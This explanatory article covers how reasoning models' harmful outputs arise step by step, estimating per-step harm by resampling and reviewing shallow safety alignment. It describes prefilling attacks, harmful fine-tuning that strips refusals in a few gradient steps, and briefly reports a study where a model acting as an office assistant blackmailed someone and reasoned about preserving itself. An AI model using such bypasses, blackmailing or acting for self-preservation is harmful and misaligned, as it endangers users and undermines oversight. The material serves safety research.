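# Where a chain of reasoning turns harmful, and whether it can recover

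## How a model writes an answer, and how its safety is trained and measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and the companies behind them train the models to refuse requests for dangerous help, for instance with making a weapon or stealing someone's identity. Sometimes the training fails and the model gives a harmful answer. The model writes that answer piece by piece, and at nearly every piece it could have continued differently. Researchers can therefore look for the point where a harmful ending became likely, and test whether the model could still have turned back afterwards.

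### One token at a time

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token can be a short word, a fragment of a longer word or a punctuation mark. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure then picks one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the longer text. This repeats until the procedure picks a special token that marks the end of the answer.

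If $x$ stands for the prompt, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for everything the model has written before that position, the probability of a whole answer $y$ is a product:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model. Every factor depends on the prompt and on all the earlier tokens of the answer, so once a token is written, it affects the rest of the answer much as the prompt does. The model also can't delete tokens. It can write a sentence that retracts the previous one, but the previous one stays in the text and still affects what follows.

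Because the procedure picks at random, the same prompt can produce different answers on different tries. Two common settings control how much the answers vary. A low "temperature" favours the most likely tokens, and a "top-p" limit excludes the least likely ones. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025), a study of four open models, used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which allow plenty of variation. Each sampled continuation is called a rollout. A model may refuse a request in nine rollouts and comply in the tenth, so researchers report safety results as rates.

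An ordinary chat model's first token after the prompt is the start of the answer the user reads. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought between special markers, then the final answer. It generates both token by token, and the answer depends on the chain of thought as well as the prompt. The chain of thought can be long. The *Chat Completions API* from the Chinese developer DeepSeek has a default limit of about 8,000 output tokens without reasoning and 64,000 with it.

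This changes where a refusal can come from. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that an ordinary chat model has to refuse or comply at the boundary between prompt and answer. In a reasoning model, the outcome could be settled as the chain of thought begins, anywhere inside it, or at the transition to the answer. A trajectory is the whole text that a model produces for one request, including both reasoning and answer. A step in a trajectory can be a token or a sentence, depending on how finely a researcher divides the text.

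### Training a model to refuse

Developers first train a model on a very large amount of text. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but has no particular tendency to refuse harmful requests until further training adds one.

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. People or other models write example answers, including refusals to harmful requests, and training adjusts the model so that those answers become more probable. The quantity it minimises is

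$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

a sum with one term for each token of the example. The model learns to write each next token of a good refusal given that everything before it was also a good refusal.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and each answer receives a single number as a reward. The reward may come from a second model trained on people's judgements or from a language model given grading instructions. Training then makes answers with high rewards more likely and answers with low rewards less likely. The reward is usually given for the finished answer as a whole, so it doesn't show how each sentence affected it.

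Preference optimisation starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Its best-known form, Direct Preference Optimization, skips the separate reward model and directly widens the gap

$$\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. A pair might set a refusal against a harmful answer to the same request. The comparison again covers whole answers.

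The frozen copy has a second use. A model that chases reward without restraint can drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Training then maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the new model and the frozen copy, with $\beta$ setting how strict the leash is. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

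$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the trained model and the frozen copy agree, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. Suppose the frozen copy gives "I" and "Sure" a probability of 0.5 each as the first token, and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence at that position is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2$, or about 0.37. The divergence for a whole answer is the sum of these per-token terms, averaged over answers that the trained model writes. The change doesn't have to be spread evenly, so a model can change a little everywhere or a great deal in its opening words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that current safety training mostly changes the opening words.

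Reasoning models get their safety training by more varied routes. The four that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied make a useful sample:

- Two are small models that DeepSeek made by distillation, which means supervised fine-tuning on the output of a larger "teacher". They learned from about 800,000 samples written by DeepSeek-R1. The teacher had been through reinforcement learning with a safety reward model, itself trained on 106,000 prompts with safe or unsafe labels. For the two small models DeepSeek documents no safety training at all, so whatever caution they have probably came across with the samples.
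- Qwen3-8B also learned from a larger teacher and skipped every reinforcement-learning stage.
- GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, went through deliberative alignment. It first learned by supervised fine-tuning to recall written safety policies and reason about them in its chain of thought. Reinforcement learning followed, with a judge model that knew about safety supplying the reward.

A difference between two of these models in where they refuse may therefore reflect their training as much as anything general about reasoning.

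### Prefilling

A model continues whatever text it receives, so someone else can write the beginning of its answer. This is called prefilling, and the inserted text is a prefill. According to *Prefix Use Cases*, by the French developer Mistral, the model receives the prefill as part of its input, after the user's question, instead of generating it. In one example, the user asks for the capital of France, the prefill is "The Capital of France is", and the model adds "Paris".

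Programmers prefill answers for everyday reasons, such as forcing a data format that other software can parse, skipping an introductory sentence, or resuming an answer that broke off. Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware controls the entire text and can always prefill. Companies that offer models through their own interfaces decide whether to allow prefilling, and in 2026 their policies differ.

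DeepSeek offers prefilling as a beta feature, and in reasoning mode a developer can supply the start of both the chain of thought and the answer. Mistral, Huawei Cloud and Groq, which hosts other developers' open models, also support prefilling answers.

Anthropic has instead moved away from prefilling, which it used to recommend to customers, though never in combination with extended reasoning. It dropped the feature with Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*, and requests with a prefill to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 return an error. Older Claude models still accept prefills. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives as the reason that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most prefills unnecessary. The same page lists getting around needless refusals among the old uses.

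OpenAI documents its position less clearly. In its API reference, it presumes that any assistant message in a request is the model's earlier output. In the forum thread *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message*, someone who appears to be a user and not staff says that OpenAI does not let a request continue such a message.

Researchers can use a prefill to put a model at a chosen point in a trajectory and watch what it does next. An attacker can also use one, choosing an opening that leads the model to continue with harmful content, which is called a prefilling attack. The companies' restrictions limit this on their own services, but Qi and colleagues and Yamaguchi and colleagues ran their experiments on open models, where those restrictions don't apply.

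### Scoring safety

Researchers measure a model's safety by giving it a fixed set of harmful requests and counting the harmful answers. HEx-PHI, the set that Qi and colleagues used, has 330 requests across 11 kinds of harmful use. AdvBench is an older collection of short, blunt instructions. StrongREJECT combines a set of requests with a scoring method. WildJailbreak, from the Allen Institute for AI, is far larger and includes disguised requests modelled on tricks real users have tried, along with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Researchers also combine sets. Yamaguchi and colleagues pooled five and removed duplicates, leaving 1,946 prompts. They deliberately included borderline requests, because a request that every model refuses every time doesn't help explain where refusals come from.

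Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so another language model usually grades them. This judge receives the request, the answer and a set of instructions, and returns a verdict. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and reported the share of requests that led to a harmful answer. They call this share the harmfulness rate when nobody is attacking the model, and the attack success rate when somebody is. The base version of Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, had a harmfulness rate of 68.6%, and its safety-trained chat version had a rate of zero. For Google's Gemma-7B, the rates were 85.4% and 2.1%. By this measure the training had worked very well, although attacks later produced much higher rates in the same kind of model.

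An attack success rate also depends on the number of tries. If a model complies with a harmful request in 4% of rollouts, a single try will nearly always fail, but the chance of at least one harmful answer in 25 independent tries is $1 - 0.96^{25}$, or about 64%. Two papers can report very different rates for the same model if one samples a single answer per request and the other samples many and counts the attack as successful if any of them is harmful.

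The StrongREJECT judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 rather than giving a yes or no. It combines a check for refusal with ratings of how specific and how convincing the answer is, so a vague, useless answer scores lower than a detailed one. This improves on counting every non-refusal as harmful, but it makes averages harder to interpret. A mean of 0.5 could come from a model that gives full help half the time or from one that always gives half-useful help.

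A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on all these sets but be useless. Over-refusal tests therefore count how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen process on a computer. OR-Bench, one of the five sets that Yamaguchi and colleagues drew on, is a large collection of such requests. A lower attack success rate means little without the over-refusal rate, because a developer can lower the first by letting the second rise.

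A refusal from a commercial service does not necessarily come from the model. Anthropic runs separate safety classifiers on requests to Claude Fable 5 and on its answers as they appear, and a classifier can stop an answer partway through. Someone who tests the service from outside therefore measures the model and the classifiers together.

The judges described so far can miss harm that occurs before the final answer, which matters more when studying trajectories. The judge that Yamaguchi and colleagues used receives only the prompt and the final answer, so the score is zero if the chain of thought works out a dangerous procedure in detail but the answer declines to help. Whether that reasoning puts anyone at risk depends on who can read it. DeepSeek returns it along with the answer. Anthropic never returns the raw chain of thought of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so neither users nor outside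 evaluators can read it. A final score also doesn't show when an answer turned harmful. An answer that was heading for harm from its first word and one that went wrong near the end after a long stretch of caution can both score 1, so telling them apart requires measuring harm at each step.

### Five sentences

Suppose someone asks a reasoning model for an email that will get a colleague to reveal a password. In the invented trajectory below, the first four sentences are chain of thought, and the fifth begins the final answer.

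1. The user wants an email that persuades a colleague to give up a password.
2. Companies do run security drills with emails like this, so it might be for a drill.
3. The user hasn't mentioned a drill, though, and tricking someone out of a password is fraud.
4. Still, the request is polite, and I can keep the email fairly general.
5. Here is an email you can send.

The five sentences are followed by a complete and convincing email that any judge would score as harmful, and any of the five might have been the turning point. The first restates the request flatly, which might have made the model more likely to comply than if it had called the request worrying. The second gives an excuse for complying. The third raises an objection, and perhaps most continuations from there would have ended in a refusal, or perhaps the model was going to comply whatever it wrote about fraud. The fourth sets the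 objection aside, relying on the excuse in the second without repeating it. The fifth is the first that the user reads, but the outcome may have been mostly settled by then. We can't identify the turning point from the text alone, because it records only what the model wrote and not what else it might have written from the same point.

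## Measuring harm at each step

To find the turning point in the password trajectory, we need to know how likely a harmful ending was after each of its five sentences. Researchers can estimate this by letting the model continue many times from the end of each sentence.

### The chance of a harmful ending

The definitions come from Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, a mathematical paper about safety training. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Suppose a judge gives every finished output a harm score between 0 and 1. The conditional expected harm after step $t$ is the average score over everything the model might still write, with likelier continuations counting for more:

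$$h_t = \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y) \mid x, y_{\le t}]$$

If the judge's output is only yes or no, $h_t$ is the probability that the model's final output will be harmful. The value before the model has written anything is $h_0$. After the last step, nothing is left to average over, so the value equals the actual harm score. Young treats each token as a step, but the same definition works for sentences, which the examples here use.

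The jump at step $t$ is the change that the step brings, $\Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$. Here are invented values for the password trajectory:

| Text so far | Chance of a harmful ending | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.40 | |
| 1. Restates the request flatly | 0.85 | +0.45 |
| 2. Suggests it might be a security drill | 0.90 | +0.05 |
| 3. Objects that this is fraud | 0.55 | −0.35 |
| 4. Sets the objection aside | 0.95 | +0.40 |
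| 5. Begins the answer | 0.99 | +0.04 |
| The finished email | 1.00 | +0.01 |

The jumps add up to 0.60, and together with the starting value of 0.40 they give the final harm of 1. This always works, because each value of $h$ enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and everything cancels except the first and the last:

$$\text{Harm}(y) = h_0 + \sum_t \Delta_t$$

Before the model writes a step, the possible jumps in the chance of harm average to zero, because the current value is already an average over all possible next sentences. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. A gambler's total winnings in a fair game are another example.

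### How much a position decides

A jump belongs to one trajectory. To find out how much a position matters across all the outputs a model could give to a prompt, Young averages the squared jump there and calls the result harm information:

$$I_t = \mathbb{E}[\Delta_t^2]$$

Squaring makes rises and falls count alike, so a position where the model often turns to a refusal has high harm information too.

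Harm information also adds up. Over all positions, it sums to the total variance of the final harm score, meaning how much the score varies from one output to the next. To see why, square the sum of the jumps. This gives the squared jumps plus products of jumps at different positions. Each product averages to zero, because whatever the earlier jump was, the later one still averages to zero. Only the squares remain:

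$$\text{Var}(\text{Harm}) = \sum_t I_t$$

Suppose the model has just two ways to open its response to the password request. With probability 0.4 it restates the request flatly, and the chance of harm rises from 0.40 to 0.85. With probability 0.6 it calls the request worrying, and the chance falls to 0.10. The average is still $0.4 \times 0.85 + 0.6 \times 0.10 = 0.40$, as it must be. The jumps are +0.45 and −0.30, so

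$$I_1 = 0.4 \times 0.45^2 + 0.6 \times 0.30^2 = 0.135.$$

A yes-or-no outcome with probability 0.40 has a variance of $0.40 \times 0.60 = 0.24$. The first sentence therefore accounts for $0.135 / 0.24$, or 56%, of the variance in whether the output will be harmful. The other 0.105 is the average variance remaining after the first sentence, and it is divided among the later sentences.

A position can contain a large jump and still have little harm information. If one token in a hundred raises the chance of harm from 0.40 to certainty, while the other tokens barely change it, that token has a jump of 0.60. But its position accounts for only about 1.5% of the variance, because the model so rarely writes that token. Jumps are therefore useful for investigating one bad answer, while harm information is needed to find where a model's outcomes are generally decided. If harm information is zero from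 some position onwards, the outcome no longer varies, and Young uses that fact to study what training can and can't change.

### Estimating it by resampling

Researchers can't average over every possible continuation, so they estimate the average by resampling. They cut the trajectory after a step, let the model continue from there many times, have a judge score each continuation, and take the mean. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that studying a single chain of thought is not enough to show what influenced an outcome, and they measure the effect of a partial chain by resampling only the text that follows it.

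With $n$ rollouts and a yes-or-no judge, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{h_t(1-h_t)}{n}}.$$

The standard error is largest when $h_t$ is 0.5, where it is 0.16 with ten rollouts and 0.05 with a hundred. Ten rollouts take little compute but give an imprecise estimate. Even if all ten are safe, the true chance of harm could be as high as 0.26, since a model with that chance would produce ten safe rollouts about 5% of the time.

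A jump is the difference between two estimates, so its error is larger, up to 0.22 with ten rollouts on each side. The problem is worse when searching for the biggest jump. In a trajectory of about 56 sentences where the chance of harm stayed at 0.5, ten rollouts per cut would typically produce an apparent jump of around 0.5 somewhere by luck. Harm information is affected most, because squaring stops positive and negative errors from cancelling. If the true jump were zero, its estimated square would still average up to 0.05, about a fifth of the total variance in the password example.

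More rollouts solve this, but it can take 200 at each cut to get the error on a jump down to 0.05. The 1,018 labelled reasoning traces in *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) average about 56 sentences, so mapping one trace sentence by sentence at that precision would take over 11,000 rollouts. A sensible compromise is to resample coarsely first, then use most of the rollouts where the estimate seems to change, and confirm any large jump with fresh ones.

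Even a precisely measured jump can understate a sentence's importance. Suppose the model would have set the fraud objection aside in almost every continuation, in one wording or another. The sentence that does so would show almost no jump, because the estimate before it already allows for this, even though the outcome might depend on the objection being set aside. *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of which reasoning sentences matter, calls such sentences overdetermined. It warns that simple resampling can misjudge their importance because the replacement sentences often mean the same as the original, and it recommends a measure that accounts for how different the replacements are. Macar and colleagues go further and keep resampling until the content of a sentence has disappeared from the chain, then check how the outcome changes. They also count the attempts this takes, which shows how readily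 the model returns to the same idea.

Writing a replacement sentence by hand could save effort, but Macar and colleagues found that such edits had small and unstable effects in decision-making tasks compared with resampling. Handwritten text can put the model in a situation it would never otherwise have reached, so the model's own continuations are the safer basis for estimating $h_t$.

### Critical windows

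In the password example, the chance of harm changes a lot in three sentences and little in the other two. The numbers are invented, but there are reasons to expect that pattern in real models. In *Blink of an eye*, Li, Karan and Chen (2025) offer a general theory of why a feature of an output can emerge within a few steps, which they call a critical window.

The basic experiment is to delete part of the end of a finished output and have the same model complete it again. If only the last few lines of a story about a cat are deleted, the new ending will almost certainly still be about a cat. If everything back to before the cat appears is deleted, the new story may well be about a dog. A researcher can vary how much is deleted to find the point at which the story became almost certain to be about a cat.

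The main theorem concerns a narrow group of outputs inside a broader one, such as cat stories among pet stories. Suppose a story is cut so that the remaining text looks nearly the same whether the story was about a cat or another pet, but still clearly belongs to a pet story. Under the theorem, the new completions will be distributed almost exactly like pet stories in general. The critical window for "cat" lies between that cut and the deepest cut that still keeps the story about a cat.

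The proof is short because a language model's continuation depends only on the text it already has. If cat stories and dog stories leave the same remaining text, the model can't continue them differently. If the remaining text rules out everything but pet stories, the model will rarely produce anything else. The theorem also gives a bound on the error,

$$\epsilon\left(1 + \frac{\max(1, W)}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

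where $\epsilon$ measures how far the two conditions are from holding perfectly and $W$ is the total probability of outputs outside the broad group divided by that of outputs inside it.

This helps explain sudden changes in the chance of harm. Suppose 40% of a model's answers to some request are harmful, and that 90% of the harmful answers but only 1% of the safe ones begin with "Sure". Once the model has written "Sure", the chance that the answer is harmful rises to $0.36 / (0.36 + 0.006)$, or 98%, because that token is 90 times as likely to begin a harmful answer as a safe one. If each token were only 1.2 times as likely in a harmful answer as in a safe one, it would take about 25 such tokens in a row to reach 98%.

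Li, Karan and Chen work out a similar case for mathematics problems, treating a solution as a walk in which a strong solver is slightly more likely than a weak one to step in the right direction. The length of the window depends on how different the two solvers are, not on the length of the solution, so the window is a small part of a long enough solution. But the theorem doesn't always guarantee a short window. If a feature builds up gradually, there may be no cut that meets both conditions, and the bound is then of no use.

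The first test of the theory was an exercise in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, filled each of five blanks with one of two words. Its text was then cut at different points, and the model generated 10,000 new completions from those cuts. The probability of getting the original answers again jumped exactly where the text first identified each chosen word, sometimes by its opening letter.

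They then tested ordinary reasoning, using three small models and seven benchmarks of mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge. They took 400 questions from each benchmark and resampled 100 times at each cut. They counted a critical window wherever the chance of reaching the original answer rose by more than 0.5 between neighbouring cuts. Sampling error is unlikely to produce a rise that large, because with 100 rollouts the standard error of the rise is at most about 0.07. On MATH, a set of competition problems, critical windows appeared in 42.2% of solutions from Llama, 30.2% from Microsoft's Phi-3 and 16.6% from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5.

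In one example, Qwen was asked how many quadrilaterals can be drawn using the corners and centre of a pentagon. It incorrectly wrote that the centre had to be one of the four points, which led to an answer of 10 instead of 15. The window covered this claim and the start of the calculation based on it.

Solutions with critical windows were less accurate than solutions without them for every model and benchmark. The gap ranged from 3 percentage points for Qwen on algebra word problems to 73 points for Llama on easy science questions. This doesn't establish that windows cause errors, because windows can appear only when the outcome is uncertain, which tends to be when the question is hard. When a question is easy for a model, nearly every rollout gives the same correct answer from the start, so there is no room for a jump. These tests show that an answer can become fixed within a short stretch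 of reasoning, but not how often this happens when the request is harmful.

### Harmful text, rising risk and a reader's objection

Where a trajectory "went wrong" can mean the step whose text is harmful, the step that made a harmful ending more likely, or the first step a reader would object to. In the password trajectory, these are all different. The harmful text is the email, which comes after the fifth sentence, when the chance of a harmful ending is already 0.99. That chance rises most at the flat restatement and at the decision to set the objection aside. A careful reader might object first to the excuse about a security drill, although that sentence raises the chance by only 0.05.

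Benchmarks that label reasoning sentence by sentence mostly record what the text says and how a reader interprets it. Kakkar and colleagues gave 56,931 sentences one of 16 labels for the part each plays, such as breaking a harmful task into steps or noting a risk. A model did most of the labelling after people had labelled 691 sentences. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between people was 0.74 in one group and 0.80 in another, which is good for such fine distinctions. The labelling model saw the whole reasoning trace, and its labels depend on what comes later. A sentence observing that something is illegal counts as acknowledging a risk if a refusal follows, and as a token gesture if harmful help follows. Such labels are reasonable for describing a finished trace, but they can't show whether the outcome was still open when the reasoning model wrote the sentence, which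 resampling can show.

*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) splits reasoning into short labelled chunks and measures the share of reasoning tokens that are directly harmful, separately from the risk in the final answer. GPT-4o assigned the labels, which matched human annotators' 89% of the time. Among the 19 models tested, the share of harmful tokens ranged from under 2% for Qwen3-32B to 41% for the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model. Another score compares the overall direction of the reasoning with the answer. It assigns each type of chunk a fixed value and gives later chunks more weight. These fixed weights build in an assumption that late steps matter most, but in the password example the largest jump comes at the first step, the flat restatement.

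Alarming sentences in a model's reasoning don't necessarily influence what it does. Macar and colleagues studied scenarios in which a model acting as an office assistant can blackmail someone. Some of its reasoning mentioned preserving itself, which a reader would surely find alarming, but resampling showed that those sentences had little effect on whether it blackmailed anyone.

An unsafe thought can also be followed by a refusal, as when a model considers several ways to trick the colleague and then politely declines to help. The first few sentences of its reasoning are harmful, but if the judge scores only the final answer, the chance of harm $h_t$ may rise a little and then drops to zero. If the judge scores the reasoning as well, $h_t$ reaches 1 as soon as the dangerous material appears and stays there, because the model can't delete it. The right choice of judge depends on who can read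 the reasoning.

The opposite problem is a series of harmless-looking steps that add up to harm. Suppose the chance of a harmful ending starts at 0.40 and each of twelve sentences raises it by 0.05. The harmful ending is certain by the last sentence, yet no sentence stands out and a reader might not object to any of them. This kind of harm has no critical window. It is a particular concern with agents, models that carry out tasks by using software, because each action can look routine by itself. For monitoring agents, *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) separately marks the first visible sign of risk, the action that breaks a rule and the last point at which stepping in would still prevent the harm.

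### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou et al., 2026) measured how often a model's reasoning and its answer differ in safety. The researchers gave each of 15 reasoning models about 41,000 prompts from seven collections of harmful requests and real conversations. Two judge models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3, scored the reasoning and the answer separately from 1 to 5 on twenty kinds of harm. Either one counted as unsafe if the judges' average score for it reached 4 on any kind of harm.

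A "leak" is unsafe reasoning followed by an answer that isn't unsafe. In one case, someone asked GLM-Z1-9B, an open Chinese model, how to poison a person's food. The reasoning went through types of poison and ways to avoid detection before reaching a refusal, and the answer declined to help and referred the user to the emergency services. An "escape" is an unsafe answer that follows reasoning that isn't unsafe. Someone asked the same model for recipes that could exist in the video game Half-Life 2. The reasoning discussed the game's setting and sorted possible recipes into categories, but the answer gave instructions for real explosive and incendiary weapons.

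The rates for a selection of the models were:

| Model | Leaks | Escapes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 3.05% | 0.63% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.57% | 1.69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.84% | 0.79% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 0.63% | 0.18% |
| Gemini-Pro-3.1 | 0.49% | 0.20% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 0.08% | 0.11% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.02% | 0.03% |

Across all 15, leaks ranged from 0.02% to 3.05% of prompts and escapes from 0.03% to 1.69%. These rates are low, but 3.05% of 41,000 prompts is about 1,250 leaks. Many of the prompts never led any model to produce dangerous output, which keeps the percentages down. For the weakest models, most failures probably affect both the reasoning and the answer. On a separate set of 2,000 prompts, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B produced 551 unsafe reasoning traces and 587 unsafe answers, far more than its leak and escape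 rates could account for.

Reasoning was on average more harmful than answers in every model, as Li, Hou and colleagues emphasise, but the largest average gap was 0.028 points on a five-point scale, and escapes were more common than leaks in six of the 15 models. A developer who checked only the reasoning would therefore miss some failures, as would one who checked only the answers.

The smallest figures deserve little weight. A judge that wrongly flags one safe text in a thousand could by itself produce a rate of about 0.1%, as high as the rates for several of the better models. In a comparison with three people, the judges agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with one another. But that check used 80 examples chosen to balance the different kinds of failure, which is too few to reveal a rare false alarm among tens of thousands of safe outputs. The cutoff also creates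 some escapes, because reasoning that scores 3.5 before an answer that scores 4 counts as one, although the two are almost equally harmful.

Leaks and escapes also don't show when the outcome became likely, because the study scored one finished trajectory per prompt and didn't resample. In the Half-Life case, the reasoning included a plan for a category of military and combat items. The chance of a dangerous answer may have jumped at that sentence, which contains no harmful instructions, or it may equally have jumped in the answer. Finding out would require rollouts from each point.

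### Whose chance of harm?

An obvious objection is that $h_t$ isn't a property of the text. A different model, or the same model at another temperature, would continue the same five sentences differently, and another judge would score the results differently. If changing any of these moves the turning point, the turning point may not be real.

$h_t$ depends on the model by design, because whether a trajectory can still recover depends on the model that continues it. A cautious model may recover after a sentence from which a careless model would not. Researchers can study this difference by giving two models the same partial trajectory and comparing their rollouts. Once further training has changed a model, its old values of $h_t$ no longer apply, even to text that it wrote itself.

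Choosing the sampling settings is harder. At a temperature of zero, the model always writes the same thing, so the chance of harm is 0 or 1 from the beginning and never jumps. At an extremely high temperature, every token is equally likely, so earlier text doesn't affect what comes next. Li, Karan and Chen tried four temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 on the MATH problems and found no simple rule. The frequency and size of the windows changed differently for each model. Since a jump found at one temperature may not appear at another, the practical choice is to measure at the settings people actually use and report them.

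Young treats the judge's harm score as fixed and known, but acknowledges that in practice it comes from an imperfect model. How much this matters depends on the type of error. A judge that misses a fifth of harmful endings at random would turn the values 0.40, 0.85 and 0.10 in the password example into 0.32, 0.68 and 0.08. This shrinks every jump by a fifth but doesn't move the turning point. A judge that tends to miss harm when the answer opens with a warning is a bigger problem, because it would make the warning look like the moment the model turned back. Scoring the same rollouts with a second judge is a practical check, since it takes much less compute than generating them. If the jump appears at the same step under both judges, it is unlikely to come from one judge's errors.

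Better measurement won't remove two difficulties. The harm information at each position differs from prompt to prompt, and Young has no principled way to combine these profiles into one figure for a model. The calculation also uses tokens, although harm depends on meaning. A model may commit to an idea early and then express it in many different ways, so two trajectories can turn harmful at the same idea but at quite different token positions. Sentences are closer to ideas than tokens are, which is a good reason to use them for reasoning models, but they don't line up neatly from one rollout to the next either.

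## Safety that lives in the first few output tokens

In the password example, the first sentence of reasoning accounted for more than half of the variance in the outcome. In an ordinary chat model, just a few tokens can decide the outcome. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment, meaning that safety training has changed the base model's probabilities mainly at the first few output tokens, enough to make it open with a refusal, and left later probabilities mostly unchanged.

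Their extreme case makes the problem clear. Write $a$ for a harmful answer to the request $x$, $a_1$ for its first token and $a_{>1}$ for the rest. Suppose training reduces the probability of the first token to zero but leaves the model certain to continue once that token is there:

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \pi(a_1 \mid x) \times \pi(a_{>1} \mid x, a_1) = 0 \times 1 = 0$$

This model never gives the harmful answer by itself, so it gets a perfect score on any test that only sends it requests. But if someone else supplies $a_1$, the model writes the rest of that answer, so this one token raises the chance of a harmful ending from 0 to 1. A slightly less safe version, which writes $a_1$ once in a hundred answers, would have all its harm information at the first position, because no later token changes the outcome.

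A model with no safety training often complies with harmful requests even when nobody is attacking it. A shallowly aligned model refuses plain harmful requests and fails only when its answer starts in the wrong way. A deeply aligned model could still return to a refusal after a harmful start. Ordinary safety scores don't distinguish shallow from deep alignment because both kinds of model refuse at the first token, so tests have to cover what the model does after the opening tokens.

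### Four experiments on Llama-2 and Gemma

In 2024, Qi and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. Both models are several generations old and the numbers are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the same experimental designs.

They first noticed how uniform the refusals were. On the HEx-PHI requests, Llama-2's chat version opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma's opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. They then prefilled openings like these into the base models and let the models finish. The share of harmful answers fell steeply:

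| Prefilled opening | Llama-2 base | Gemma base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

In ordinary writing, people who say "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom go on to help, and a base model learns that pattern from its training text. Safety training could therefore achieve almost all of its measured effect just by making such openings likely. But forcing the opening provides no way to decide when to refuse. In *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), a forced refusal opening made Llama-3.1-8B safe on 99.0% of AdvBench requests, but also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 10% to 29% on one test set and from 11% to 24% on another. Even a shallowly aligned model has learned which requests to refuse as well as how to begin a refusal.

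The prefilled base models show that a shortcut exists. To test whether developers' training uses it, Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between chat and base models token by token. They used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to write harmful answers to all 330 HEx-PHI requests. At each position in an answer, they gave both models the request and the answer so far, then compared the models' probabilities for the next token. In both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted its next words much as the base model did.

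Some of that decline would probably appear between any two related models, because later tokens have more text before them, which leaves the models less room to differ. The curve also doesn't show how the chat model would continue a harmful answer. The third experiment tested this directly by prefilling the first $k$ tokens of the same harmful answers and letting the chat models continue. Llama-2's attack success rate rose from near zero to 42.1% with five prefilled tokens, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. Most of the increase came from the first five tokens, and the next 35 added only about 15 percentage points. With 40 tokens, the chat model's rate was most of the way to the 68.6% that the base model reached without a prefill.

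In the last experiment, the researchers trained Llama-2's chat version on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Each gradient step (one adjustment of the model's weights) used a batch of 64 examples. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The largest changes came in the first few tokens. A model that nearly always opens with "I cannot" gives any other opening very little probability, so the training loss is highest at those positions and changes the model's predictions most there. This would explain why so little training could undo the model's safety, since it mainly had to change the opening.

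### Protecting the first five tokens

If a model's safety depends on its opening, then holding the opening in place during fine-tuning should preserve it. Qi and colleagues tested this with a training objective that weakens the adjustment at any token whose probability has already risen. Their weight on the adjustment at position $t$ can be written as

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r_t^{\beta_t}},$$

where $r_t$ is the token's probability under the fine-tuned model divided by its probability under the original chat model. At the start the two models are the same, so $r_t$ and $w_t$ are both 1 and training proceeds as usual. As the token becomes likelier, the weight shrinks, and a larger $\beta_t$ makes it shrink faster.

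They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once fine-tuning has made a token ten times as likely as before, further adjustment has 48% of its usual strength at the first token, 2% at the second to fifth, and 89% later in the answer. Fine-tuning can therefore still change the later text almost freely.

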